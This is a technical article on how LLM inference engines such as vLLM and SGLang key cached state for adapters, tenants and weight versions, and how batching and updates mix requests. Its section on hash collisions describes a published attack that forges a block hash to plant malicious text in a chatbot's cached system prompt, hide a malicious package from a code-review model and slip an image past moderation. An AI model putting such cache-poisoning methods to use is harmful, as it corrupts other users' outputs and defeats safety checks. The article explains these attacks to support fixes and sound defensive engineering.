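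Names make better cache keys if nobody reuses them. SGLang 0.5.20 identifies an adapter loaded at launch by its name and file path. In a test by Song and colleagues with 200 reviews, this kept two opposite adapters apart, and accuracy stayed at 92%. But when they replaced an adapter's file without changing its name or path, the new adapter loaded the old one's cached state for all 5,376 tokens of the prefix. Two copies of the same adapter at different paths had different keys and shared no state. SGLang gives adapters loaded after launch a new random ID each time, so two workers that load the same file can't share its state either.

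NVIDIA's Dynamo, which routes requests among workers, similarly keeps a separate set of block hashes for each adapter, according to the company's *LoRA Adapters*. Docs.rs' *dynamo_kv_hashing*, the reference for Dynamo's hashing code, shows that the hash starts from the salt and the adapter's name.

The most reliable way to identify an adapter is to hash its contents. For SGLang, Song and colleagues hash the name, format, shape and bytes of every tensor, and the relevant settings. An adapter therefore keeps its identity when its file is moved but gets a new one when the file is replaced with different weights. Their version for vLLM uses the adapter's name instead, so it is safe only if the operator gives every new set of weights a new name.

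When an engine is started with its number format on "auto", the actual format is set when the engine allocates memory, and two workers with identical launch commands can end up with different formats. The cache key has to contain the format each worker actually uses.

Even a correct cache key fails if only part of the system uses it. In vLLM, the scheduler looks up state before the prefill, and the worker stores new state afterwards. The scheduler has the adapter's name and the salt, but the worker's copy of the request may have neither. If a developer adds the adapter only to the scheduler's key, the scheduler looks for entries marked "adapter A" while the worker stores entries without a mark. Every lookup then misses, and the service recomputes every prefix without reporting an error. Song and colleagues avoid this by passing one descriptor with the request to both the scheduler and the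 worker.

### What complete keys cost

With all five values in the key, none of the tested combinations of vLLM or SGLang workers loaded another configuration's state, and each could still reuse its own. Each value prevents a different kind of reuse. In one vLLM test with neither the adapter nor the salt in the key, the retriever loaded 640 tokens from another adapter and 672 from another salt group. Adding only the adapter stopped reuse across adapters but not across salt groups, and adding only the salt did the opposite. With both in the key, the retriever loaded nothing from either, and legitimate reuse stayed at 656 tokens.

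The extra work had no measurable effect on speed. When a request's state was already in the store, the time to first token changed by no more than 0.34 milliseconds on average, while repeated runs of the same test differed by about 3 milliseconds. A small slowdown could therefore have gone unnoticed, but computing the digest for a request takes only 12.7 microseconds. Hashing a 40 MB adapter takes about a second the first time a worker loads it.

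The main drawback of complete keys is that they take up more space. Twelve prefixes on vLLM's filesystem store took up 214 MB with incomplete keys, however many configurations used them. With complete keys, they took up 428 MB for two configurations, 642 MB for three and 856 MB for four. If the store can't grow, the extra copies cause the loss of throughput described earlier. To plan capacity, an operator should multiply the size of the common prefixes by the number of configurations and salt groups that use them.

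### When different inputs produce the same hash

A hash has a fixed length, so two different inputs can in principle produce the same one. vLLM originally used Python's built-in hash function, which returns 64 bits. CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a copy of vLLM's security advisory, considers a cache of 50,000 messages that average 300 tokens. At 16 tokens per block this is about 940,000 blocks, and each new request looks up about 19. The chance of an accidental match is

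940,000 × 19 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in a trillion

per request, as in the advisory. Accidents of this kind are too rare to matter to most services.

But an attacker can produce a match deliberately. *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that Python 3.12 made the hash of the empty value None a fixed constant. The first block has no parent, so vLLM's chain started from that constant and an attacker could calculate every hash in advance.

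In *Cache Me, Catch You*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues gave a malicious block of text the same hash as a legitimate one. They ran the chatbot Grok's published system prompt on a small open model in vLLM 0.6.4 and chose the 16-token block that contains the date. They wrote a substitute with 12 tokens of malicious text, which redefined the name of a common software package, and searched for four padding tokens that would make its hash match the original. Python's hash function is reversible, so they could search forward from the start of the block and backward from the target hash until the two searches met. The search took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost around five cents.

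The attacker has to send the substitute before anyone sends the real block. Chatbots that put the date in their instructions give the attacker a chance every night, when a block with the new date replaces the old one. If the attack succeeds, every later user who shares the cache loads the state for the malicious text instead of the date.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues used the same method to keep a code-review model from detecting a malicious package. The attacker first submitted a harmless file with the same hash as the malicious one, and the model then loaded the harmless file's state for both.

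vLLM fixed the vulnerability in version 0.7.2, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-25183*, and Wu and colleagues report that the first remedy was an option to start the chain from a random number. An attacker who doesn't know that number has to guess, which would take about 2⁴⁰ messages and, by their estimate, cost $88 million. Workers that share cached state must all use the same secret number, or their keys will never match. vLLM later added SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which finding any collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and made it the default in version 0.11. It adds 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most 0.2 milliseconds for a 1,000-token prompt.

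vLLM's standard SHA-256 option can give different results under different versions of Python or vLLM. For keys that have to match across environments, the documentation recommends a variant called sha256_cbor. It still offers the faster xxHash too, with a warning that collisions could leak private information between tenants.

Even a strong hash function can't separate two items if its input omits what distinguishes them. Before this was fixed, vLLM hashed an image's pixel data without its dimensions, so Wu and colleagues could stretch a photo of a dog until the model no longer recognised it and still get the same hash. When they then submitted the original photo, a moderation system reused the earlier result and let it through. SHA-256 would also have given both images the same hash, and it can't separate adapters if a connector leaves the adapter out of the hashed input.

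### What current software puts in its keys

The software changes quickly, and its documentation doesn't always specify what a key contains. The table's entries for the three vLLM connectors come mainly from the audit by Song and colleagues, who confirmed the collisions at runtime for LMCache and the filesystem connector but only read the code for Mooncake.

| Software | In the key | Missing or undocumented |
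|---|---|---|
| vLLM, inside a worker | Earlier blocks, tokens, adapter ID, image hash, salt | Base weights, which one worker's cache doesn't need |
| SGLang, inside a worker | Tokens, extra string for adapter or salt | Base weights, as above |
| LMCache connector | Tokens, model name, parallel layout, number format | Adapter, weight version and precision; newer versions record the salt, but may not check it at lookup |
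| vLLM filesystem connector | Tokens and basic model details | Adapter, salt, weight version and precision |
| vLLM's Mooncake connector | Tokens and basic model details | Adapter, salt, weight version and precision |
| SGLang HiCache, version 0.5.20 | Tokens, model name, salt, adapter name and path | Adapter contents, weight version and precision, cache number format |

LMCache seems to have changed since the version that Song and colleagues audited. Its command reference now describes storage quotas for each salt, with a default group for requests that have no salt, so the server must now record which salt an entry belongs to. The quotas help stop one tenant from pushing out another's state. An operator would still have to test whether a lookup rejects entries with a different salt, because the quotas don't prove that it does.

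SGLang 0.5.20 keeps requests with different salts apart in both the worker and the external store, but in version 0.5.8.post1 a request with one salt reused 1,024 tokens cached under another. For one storage option, SGLang's *HiCache Best Practices* describes a namespace built from the model's name, parallel layout and memory layout, and notes that several deployments can use the same storage folder. Two checkpoints with the same name and layouts would share a namespace.

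Until a connector includes the missing values, operators can separate versions by giving each its own model name or namespace in the store. SGLang's *HiCache Design* notes that workers share a distributed store only if they point to the same namespace and configuration. A separate namespace works for weights and number formats, which stay fixed while a worker runs. It doesn't separate adapters or tenants on one worker, because all their requests go to the same namespace.

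LMCache accepts labels on individual requests. Its configuration reference, *配置参考*, gives the example of a "tenant" label that vLLM forwards with the request. Song and colleagues used such a label to carry the adapter and salt in their fix, so a gateway could add one to every request. A request that bypasses the gateway would have no label and could share state with every other unlabelled request.

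## Serving several adapters and requests in one batch

An inference engine can run requests for different adapters in one batch, on one copy of the base weights. It then has to apply the right adapter to every token as it computes. Complete cache keys don't ensure this, because they only stop a request from loading state that another adapter saved earlier.

### How one multiplication serves many adapters

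The simplest way to run an adapter is to merge it into the base weights. A merged model runs as fast as the original, but every request on the worker then gets that adapter. An engine could switch adapters by subtracting one and adding the next, but *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) argues against this for busy services, because requests for different adapters would have to take turns. Rounding could also leave the base weights slightly altered after many switches.

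S-LoRA keeps the adapters separate from the base weights, and so does the system that Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, describe. Both write a token's input as a row, which reverses the order of the adapter's two matrices, and compute

y_i = x_i W + x_i A_a(i) B_a(i)

where a(i) is the adapter that token i's request asked for. The first term uses the same weights for everyone, so the engine computes it for the whole batch in one multiplication. The second term differs between adapters but costs little. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16 (the rank is the length of the adapter's thin side), the first term takes 16.8 million multiplications per token and the second takes 131,072, which is less than 1% as many.

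Suppose a batch holds five tokens, three from requests for a legal adapter and two from requests for a medical one. Punica places tokens for the same adapter next to each other and records where each segment ends, here after rows 3 and 5. For each weight matrix that the adapters change, it then does the following:

1. It multiplies all five rows by W.
2. It multiplies rows 1 to 3 by the legal adapter's A and rows 4 and 5 by the medical adapter's A, which shrinks each row from 4,096 numbers to 16.
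3. It multiplies the short rows by the matching B, which expands them to 4,096 numbers again, and adds the results to those of step 1.

A single kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) handles all the segments in steps 2 and 3, so the engine doesn't have to start a separate kernel for each adapter. The attention step has no weights, so it needs no adapter.

In Punica's tests, raising the batch size from 1 request to 32 lengthened a decode step on short sequences only from 11 to 13 milliseconds, which makes it attractive to batch different customers' requests together. Punica's scheduler therefore sends a new request to the GPU already running the most requests, up to 32, whichever adapters they use. Punica reached 12 times the throughput of the serving systems it was compared with and added 2 milliseconds per token. S-LoRA reached up to 4 times the throughput of vLLM's adapter support at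 the time.

Those comparisons are from 2023, and engines have since adopted the method. *Does vLLM support concurrent decoding with multiple LoRA adapters in online inference*, a thread on vLLM's user forum, describes batches that mix adapters up to a limit the operator sets. The reply calls the slowdown modest but gives no measurements.

### Loading and evicting adapters

A GPU can't hold thousands of adapters and still have room for cached state. S-LoRA stores all of them in host memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. It also fetches adapters for queued requests in advance. Punica starts copying an adapter when a request for it arrives. The copy takes about 2 milliseconds and a decode step about 30, so the current batch keeps running and the new request joins at the next step. A later system, Chameleon, caches adapters in GPU memory to avoid loading them repeatedly,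 according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025).

S-LoRA also stores adapter weights and the KV cache in one memory pool. Each page holds one vector as long as the model's hidden dimension, so a rank-16 adapter matrix takes 16 pages, the same number as the keys of 16 tokens in one layer. This design wastes little memory, but a page that held one customer's adapter can soon hold another customer's keys.

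Scheduling can also affect speed. Sheng and colleagues considered running requests for the same adapter together, which leaves more memory for the cache. They warn that this grouping can increase average latency and treat some adapters unfairly. A customer with a rarely used adapter may wait while the engine processes requests for a popular one.

### How a request gets the wrong adapter

Each request names an adapter. The engine finds the weights for that name, the slot that holds them, and the batch rows that should use that slot. A mistake in any of these steps gives the request another adapter's behaviour.

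If the engine records that the legal segment in the five-token batch ends after row 2 instead of row 3, row 3 gets the medical adapter. Say W leaves the row's input unchanged, the legal adapter adds the second number to the first, and the medical adapter adds the first to the second. An input of (1,2) then gives (1,3) instead of (3,2). As with a wrong cached key, the engine reports no error. A running legal request also gets the medical adapter, again without an error, if the engine replaces the legal adapter in slot 3 with the medical one while the request still points to that slot. A request that joins the batch before its adapter has finished loading can likewise use what remains of the slot's previous contents.

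Such a mistake can affect later requests, because the engine stores the attention keys and values produced with the medical adapter under a cache key that names the legal adapter. Later requests for the legal adapter use the correct cache key but load the medical adapter's state. After fixing an index fault, an operator therefore has to clear the worker's cache and any external store that the worker wrote to.

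Reused names cause a different problem. Suppose a provider deletes an adapter called "support" and another team uploads its own under that name. An old client that still asks for "support" gets the new team's adapter, even though every index in the engine is correct. Including the tenant in the name prevents this. Updating an adapter under the same name is riskier for cached state. In the SGLang test described earlier, an adapter whose file had been replaced loaded the old version's cached state for the whole prefix.

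Replacing an adapter in place can also change a single answer halfway through. If the engine overwrites the slot after 200 tokens of output, it computes the remaining tokens with the new weights while attending to keys and values from the old ones, which produces an answer that neither adapter would have produced alone. Moving a request between GPUs can have a similar effect. When a GPU runs out of memory, Punica cancels the newest request there and restarts it on another GPU, which reads the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. If the second GPU has a newer adapter file under the same name, the old adapter writes the first part of the answer and the new one writes the rest.

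An engine can avoid these mixtures by never overwriting a slot that a running request is using. To update an adapter, it loads the new weights into a free slot under a new identity and evicts the old adapter after its last request ends. Logging a hash of the adapter's contents with each answer also lets an operator check later which weights produced that answer.

Some newer designs deliberately change adapters partway through an answer. *LoRazor* (2026) determines how long each request needs its adapter during decoding, then releases it to reduce the number of adapters in each batch. The base weights then produce the keys and values of later tokens, so the adapter's name alone no longer identifies the state of the whole answer.

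### Activated LoRA makes reuse across adapters exact

Keeping adapters separate takes a lot of computation when several of them process the same long text. For example, a base model may answer a question, then one adapter checks the answer for invented facts and another estimates how certain it is. Ordinary adapters would each have to process the whole conversation again.

Activated LoRA avoids this by changing when the adapter applies. The developer trains the adapter together with a fixed sequence of tokens that switches it on. Tokens before that sequence use the base weights, and tokens from its start onwards use the adapted ones:

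K_before = X_before W_K
K_after = X_after (W_K + Δ_K)

X is the layer's inputs, and Δ_K is the adapter's change to the key matrix. The same rule applies to queries and values. Since a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the keys and values from before the switch are the same as the base model's in every layer, and the adapter can reuse them without approximation. An ordinary adapter can't reuse them because it applies from the first token.

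Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, built this into vLLM with two changes. The engine leaves the adapter's ID out of the hash for blocks that end before the switch. During computation, it works out each token's result with and without the adapter and chooses between them with a mask m:

result = m × base result + (1 − m) × adapted result

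where m is 1 before the switch and 0 from the switch onwards. If a conversation has 1,000 tokens and the switch comes next, the adapter reuses 62 full blocks of 16 tokens and computes only the last 8 tokens and whatever follows. The base model can also reuse blocks that an adapter computed before its switch. When it takes over again after the adapter has finished, it has to recompute everything from the switch onwards.

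This reuse is valid only if the base weights are the same version and the hash and the mask place the switch at the same position. If the hash treats a block as unadapted while the mask applies the adapter to it, the engine stores adapted keys where requests to the base model will reuse them. Customers who must not learn about each other's prompts still need different salts.

Li and colleagues tested models with 8, 70 and 123 billion parameters. A base model generated 256 tokens, then an adapter processed the conversation and generated 16. With the longest prompts, about 65,000 tokens, the adapter's step finished up to 58 times as fast as with ordinary LoRA, and its first token arrived over 100 times as fast. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, 84% of the adapter's input came from cache, compared with none for ordinary LoRA.

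These figures cover only the adapter's step in the conversation, and the short output favours a method that saves time reading the prompt. In a test with 500 requests arriving at random, the gain shrank once the cache overflowed. The adapters and prompts consisted of random values, so the tests measure speed but not answer quality. The paper relies for quality on earlier work in which activated adapters came close to ordinary ones but did slightly worse on more complex tasks. Activated adapters also needed a higher rank; the speed tests used 32 for them and 8 for ordinary LoRA.

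### DroidSpeak accepts approximate state

In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) try to reuse state between models that were not trained to share it. The sender and receiver models have the same architecture and foundation model but different weights. On an NVIDIA A100, loading the state for a 40,000-token prompt took 0.08 seconds, compared with 4 seconds to compute it.

In tests with eight pairs of models, most receivers that loaded all of their sender's state lost more than half their score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The team then replaced the state of one layer at a time. On average, only 11% of layers caused a large loss, and for a given pair these were mostly the same layers from one prompt to the next.

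DroidSpeak recomputes those layers and reuses the rest. To recompute layer 16 for the whole prompt, the receiver needs the inputs to that layer, which normally means running layers 1 to 15. DroidSpeak loads the sender's inputs to layer 16 instead. These are also slightly wrong for the receiver, and every further switch from reused to recomputed layers adds another error. If the sensitive layers are 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27, recomputing all of layers 16 to 27 is more accurate than recomputing only those seven.

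Finding the best group takes about three hours on one A100 for a 32-layer model. The team chose groups using 50 example prompts and allowed the receiver to lose up to 5% of its original score. With these groups, prefill was 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as computing everything, and a cluster handled up to 4 times as many requests. The settings used in the cluster tests kept the accuracy loss within 1%. When settings chosen on one dataset were tested on another, scores differed from the best available by 2 points on average and 4 at most.

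Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible. That may be a fair summary, but the limits apply to averages over a test set, so individual answers can lose more. The savings also depend on the pair of models. When *LRAgent* (2026) used DroidSpeak for comparison, the guideline of recomputing about a third of the layers meant recomputing 11 of 32 layers in one model and 12 of 36 in another. The stored layer inputs also take up two to four times as much space as the keys and values of the same layer.

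DroidSpeak, by design, breaks the rule that configurations with different state need different keys. An operator who wants to use it should allow reuse only between specific pairs of configurations, in a specified direction, and only for customers who have agreed to approximate answers. Any state the receiver computes on top of reused layers also needs its own key. If it were stored under the receiver's normal key, it would be served to requests that are supposed to get exact state.

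### How the size of a batch changes an answer

Two requests can affect each other even if every index is right and they share no cached state. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1234 to 1230 twice and ends with 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

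Each number in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. A large batch has enough sums to keep every GPU core busy, so each core can complete its sums alone. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results. The number of other requests in the batch therefore affects the order of addition.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the differences come from how the engine adds up a token's own numbers. The text of other requests does not enter the sum, so this is a weaker kind of influence than a wrong adapter. It can still change the wording, because a tiny difference sometimes decides which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

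Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of this. The company asked a 235-billion-parameter model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely token, and received 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

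Changes in wording can also lead to different answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

A valid cache hit can have the same effect. Suppose an attention kernel adds up tokens in blocks of 32, and a prompt has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two parts separately, it uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without the cache, it would process all 128 tokens in four blocks. The partial sums then differ even though the cached state is correct.

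### What batch-invariant kernels fix and what they cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each token's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For attention, this means fixing the size of the pieces that cached tokens are divided into, rather than the number of pieces. The kernel always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, while an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical.

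The cost is speed, because the kernel can no longer adapt to the load.

| Test | Normal mode | Batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short answers, 8-billion-parameter model on vLLM | 26 seconds | 55 seconds, or 42 with a better attention kernel |
| Gond and colleagues: 11 simultaneous requests on SGLang | 931 tokens per second | about 415 tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues: delay per output token on SGLang | 1 | 1.59 to 6.34 |
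| Xin and colleagues: delay per output token on vLLM | 1 | 2.83 to 10.3 |

In the test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all of them slowed down because they shared a batch. A provider that offers repeatable answers to individual customers should therefore run those customers' requests on separate workers, so that they don't slow down everyone else's.

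Newer designs try to reduce this overhead. LLM-42 generates tokens at normal speed, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through this check, and more than half of them never have to go back. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to keep the total batch size fixed, since many ordinary kernels then give a request the same result at any position in the batch. Detent keeps most of the fast kernels but fixes the settings that the engine would otherwise choose based on the batch. Its delay per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of normal mode after tuning for each load. These results come from the systems' own developers.

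vLLM now includes a batch-invariant mode, which its documentation still labels as beta. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it works on NVIDIA GPUs of compute capability 8.0 or higher and on some AMD and Intel hardware. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required at least 9.0, the generation of the H100. Wider support may not mean equal reliability: *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a developer's blog post, describes a test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 with the mode switched on but passed on other hardware. A scheduling bug was one of the suspected causes, so the kernels may not be at fault.

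Batch-invariant mode also changes how vLLM computes adapters. Normally, the step that shrinks each row uses atomic additions, in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so an adapter's output can vary even between two runs of the same batch. In batch-invariant mode, vLLM divides the sum into eight fixed parts and adds them in a fixed order.

If a request uses the wrong adapter index or a cache entry from the wrong version, batch-invariant kernels would reproduce the same wrong answer every time. They also don't guarantee identical results across GPU types or engine versions.

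### When requests compete for the same experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, other requests in the same batch can change an answer by more than rounding error. Some of the model's large layers are replaced with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens each expert accepts per batch, so that no expert delays the others.

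Suppose a batch has eight tokens and four experts, the router sends each token to one expert, and each expert has room for two tokens. If two tokens from another customer fill expert 1, a third token routed there has to skip the layer or go to another expert. When the third token's request runs alone, expert 1 has room for it. The model therefore performs a different computation on the same request depending on what else is in the batch, and fixing the order of addition would not remove the difference. *DiFR* (2025) describes this dependence and attributes the observation to research from 2023.

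To exploit it, an attacker would need a model that applies such a limit across customers, a place in the victim's batch, text that the router sends to the experts the victim needs, and priority over the victim's tokens when an expert fills up. The attack doesn't work if the engine sends every token to its chosen experts regardless of demand, or if it applies the limit within each request separately.

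Indirect evidence suggests that common engines don't make requests compete for an expert's limited capacity. The vLLM project lists several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b, as verified to produce output that doesn't depend on the batch. Xin and colleagues also found Detent batch-invariant on Qwen3-30B-A3B in both vLLM and SGLang. Their method assumes that each answer is mathematically a function of its own request, which would be false if customers shared a capacity limit and an expert filled up.

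This evidence covers particular models and settings on open engines, and a test would miss a limit on expert capacity if its batches never filled an expert. Providers that run their own engines may route tokens differently. An operator can check the model's configuration and the engine's routing code for an expert-capacity or token-dropping setting. A customer of a closed service can ask the provider whether such a setting applies across requests.

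## Replacing a version while the old one still serves

Adapters and batches can mix requests inside one worker. During a rolling update, requests can also mix between workers, through an external store that the old and new versions share.

### The steps of a rolling update

The operator has to give the new weights their own identity and cached state, and keep each request on one set of weights from its first token to its last.

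| Step | What the operator does | If the operator skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Hashes the new weights and puts the hash in every cache key | The system can't tell that the weights behind a name have changed |
| 2. Separate | Opens an empty namespace in the external store for the new hash | New workers load old state, and old workers load new state |
| 3. Admit | Sends the new version a small share of requests, then raises it in steps | A fault reaches every user at once, and empty caches overload the new workers |
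| 4. Assign conversations | Keeps each conversation on its version, or has the new version reread the text | The new version continues from the old one's keys and values |
| 5. Drain | Stops sending requests to old workers and lets running ones finish | Answers break off or continue under different weights |
| 6. Delete | Removes the old namespace when a rollback is no longer likely | Old prompts stay in storage and take up space |
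| 7. Verify | Checks each worker's hash and what its first requests load | A mistake in any other step goes unnoticed |

The hash has to come from the weights themselves, because names and file paths often stay the same through an update. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, a worker loaded new weights from the old path, then retrieved the old version's state for all ten test prompts, and all ten outputs changed. On SGLang, a new checkpoint under the old name reused the old version's state for 960 of about 995 prompt tokens, but reused none of it under a different name.

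Hashing a model with half a billion parameters took 1.35 seconds. At that rate, each worker would need about 22 seconds to hash an 8-billion-parameter model once and about three minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model. The hash also reduces recomputation after a rollback. If the operator restores the old weights, they have the same hash as before, so the system can reuse whatever remains of their cached state. A version counter would treat them as a third version.

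While both versions are running, the shared store needs keys that distinguish them, so that each version has its own namespace. Emptying the store is not enough, because the old workers keep writing to it until the last one stops. PSRL's *KV Cache Management* describes an option in a training framework that labels each entry with the model version and makes workers skip entries with a different label.

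The new version's cache namespace starts empty, so its requests need more prefill work at first. If 60% of input tokens normally come from cache, as in the earlier example, moving a quarter of the traffic to the new version raises total prefill work by 37.5%. The extra work shrinks as the new cache fills, so the operator should wait for the hit rate to recover before moving more traffic to it.

Long conversations complicate an update. Keeping each one on its original version avoids recomputation and sudden changes of behaviour, but the old workers have to run until the last conversation ends or reaches a deadline. Moving a conversation to the new version is safe if that version recomputes the conversation's cached state from the text. A 20,000-token conversation then needs a full prefill on its next turn, and moving thousands of them at once could slow the service for everyone.

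Where prefill and decode run on separate servers, the router also has to pair servers that hold the same weights. Otherwise one version processes the prompt and another generates the answer, even if the request never uses the shared store.

If the keys are correct, the old namespace doesn't affect the new version, so the operator can keep it for as long as a rollback is likely. To verify the update, the operator can send the same prompt to an old worker, then to a new worker, and then to a second new worker. The first new worker should load no tokens from the store, and the second should load the state that the first one saved.

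### What old state did in a simulated update

Song and colleagues had a worker running the old version fill the store, then mixed requests for both versions in different proportions. They repeated the same stream of requests with and without the weight version in the key.

With a quarter of the traffic on the new version, accuracy was 0.87 without the version in the key and 0.92 with it. Adding the version to the key cut the rate at which requests fetched old state from 0.24 to zero. If these figures cover all requests, nearly every request to the new version loaded old state when the key lacked the version. The five-point drop in average accuracy would then be a drop of about 20 points for the new version's users, so an operator who watches only the average would underestimate the fault.

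A separate test of new workers supports that interpretation. A worker that joined during the update had an empty cache of its own, but it still loaded old state on all 100 requests and scored 0.73. It scored 0.92 when the cache key included the version. Every autoscaling event or restart during an update creates such a worker.

With three quarters of the traffic on the new version, accuracy was 0.89 without the version in the key and 0.94 with it. The paper describes the effect as largest early in an update, when most of the stored state is old, but the gap is five percentage points at both of these stages.

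### Why some versions can share state without harm

The same team measured how the damage depends on model size. They trained pairs of versions to label reviews by opposite rules, then had one version in each pair load the other's state.

| Engine and model size | Reviews | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the other version's state | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, 0.5 billion parameters | 300 | 89.3% | 75.0% | below 0.001 |
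| vLLM, 7 billion | 300 | 94.7% | 90.0% | 0.004 |
| vLLM, 14 billion | 300 | 95.7% | 91.0% | 0.003 |
| vLLM, 32 billion | 300 | 95.7% | 94.3% | 0.39 |
| SGLang, 0.5 billion | 400 | 90.2% | 86.5% | 0.014 |
| SGLang, 7 billion | 400 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 0.63 |

On vLLM, the accuracy loss shrank from 14.3 points in the smallest model to 1.4 in the largest, although about 92% of prompts loaded the wrong state at every size. A loss of 1.4 points on 300 reviews could be chance, so the test doesn't show whether the largest model loses accuracy at all. The result at 7 billion parameters is more certain on vLLM, where three independently trained pairs all lost accuracy significantly.

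When a new version loads keys and values cached by the old one, its own weights still process the rest of the prompt and generate the answer, but they use the old version's representation of the prefix. The new version can still answer correctly if that representation supports the same answer. If the two versions represent the prefix differently, the old cache can change the answer the new version would have given.

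Two null results fit this account. A published instruction-tuned model scored 94% both on its own and when it loaded its base model's state on 18 of 20 prompts. On school mathematics problems, 96% of requests loaded the wrong state and accuracy fell from 76% to 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 70 tokens of each problem came from the store, and the model computed the reasoning itself. A test of this size could still miss a real loss of a few points.

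From these tests, Song and colleagues conclude that harm appears only where versions disagree on an answer that the cached prefix determines. Evidence from released models suggests that the disagreement can be subtler than opposite rules. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, gave four updated models their predecessors' cached state. Each prompt contained a long list of keys and values, and the model had to return the value for one key. The table shows results for prefixes of about 32,000 tokens. The last column gives the share of the new version's correct answers that become wrong when it uses the old state.

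| Update | New version alone | New version with old state | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.92% | 97.92% | 0.53% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.46% | 90.62% | 4.22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.52% | 31.25% | 26.53% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.21% | 13.02% | 78.30% |

Using the older Qwen version's state lowered the newer version's score by 42 points, even though nobody had trained the two to give opposite answers. The older version writes out its reasoning before it answers and the newer one answers directly, so the drop may come from a conflict over how to respond rather than over which value is right. The experiment doesn't separate that explanation from a more general mismatch between the two versions' keys and values.

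The DeepSeek-V4-Flash result shows why overall accuracy can mislead. Old state broke 13 of the new version's 49 correct answers but corrected 24 wrong ones, so the score rose. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the same update lost 7 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. In one case examined more closely, the new version without old state correctly answered that a man's father died in Washington, D.C. With old state, it answered St. Louis, which the text connected with the son.

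Tao and colleagues study this reuse as a way to save time. On three sets of longer prompts, the median speed-up for the first token was 2.1 to 5.1 times. A provider could reasonably accept that trade-off for a pair of versions it has tested, but the four updates differ so much that a good result for one is weak evidence about another.

### Weights that change inside a running worker

Reinforcement learning replaces weights far more often than a public service does. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many systems generate answers with the vLLM or SGLang inference engine, run the trainer on other chips, and send the engine new weights after every training step.

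The keys of a worker's own cache are safe only while the worker keeps the same weights. After the weights change, according to vLLM's documentation, the operator should clear both the worker's cache and the connector's, or give requests a different salt for each weight version. The salt works only if the connector includes it in its cache keys.

The order of the steps matters too. In vLLM's guide for Ascend chips, the operator pauses generation, transfers the weights, finishes the update and then resumes. The pause can cancel running requests, wait for them to finish, or freeze them until generation resumes. vLLM's deeper sleep mode discards both the weights and the cached state, then loads the new weights before it allocates memory for a new cache. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that each training framework had its own code for these steps until recently,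 and introduces a common interface.

An instruction to clear the cache may not clear every cache. A vLLM contributor, aoshen02, in *[Engine] Reset KV connector cache in pause_generation cascade*, reported that the engine's "clear cache" option emptied the worker's cache but left old blocks in the external store. The project closed the proposed fix. Its current documentation describes the option as clearing both, so an operator should check what the installed release does instead of relying on the option's name.

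A system needs a separate rule for answers that are half-finished when the new version is ready. Some answers run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a trainer that waits for the slowest one leaves expensive chips idle. Systems handle half-finished answers in three ways.

The cleanest way to replace a version is to let running answers finish. The scheduler in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each generating worker complete its current small batch before it loads new weights, so no answer mixes versions. The same paper describes an earlier system, AReaL, which interrupts answers instead. AReaL discards their cached keys and values, recomputes them from the text with the new weights, and continues generating. The text of an answer can then come from several versions, but its cached state comes from only one. *KV4-RL* (2026) and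 *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also recompute the cache before an answer resumes, and *Arctic-SWE* clears every cache at each update.

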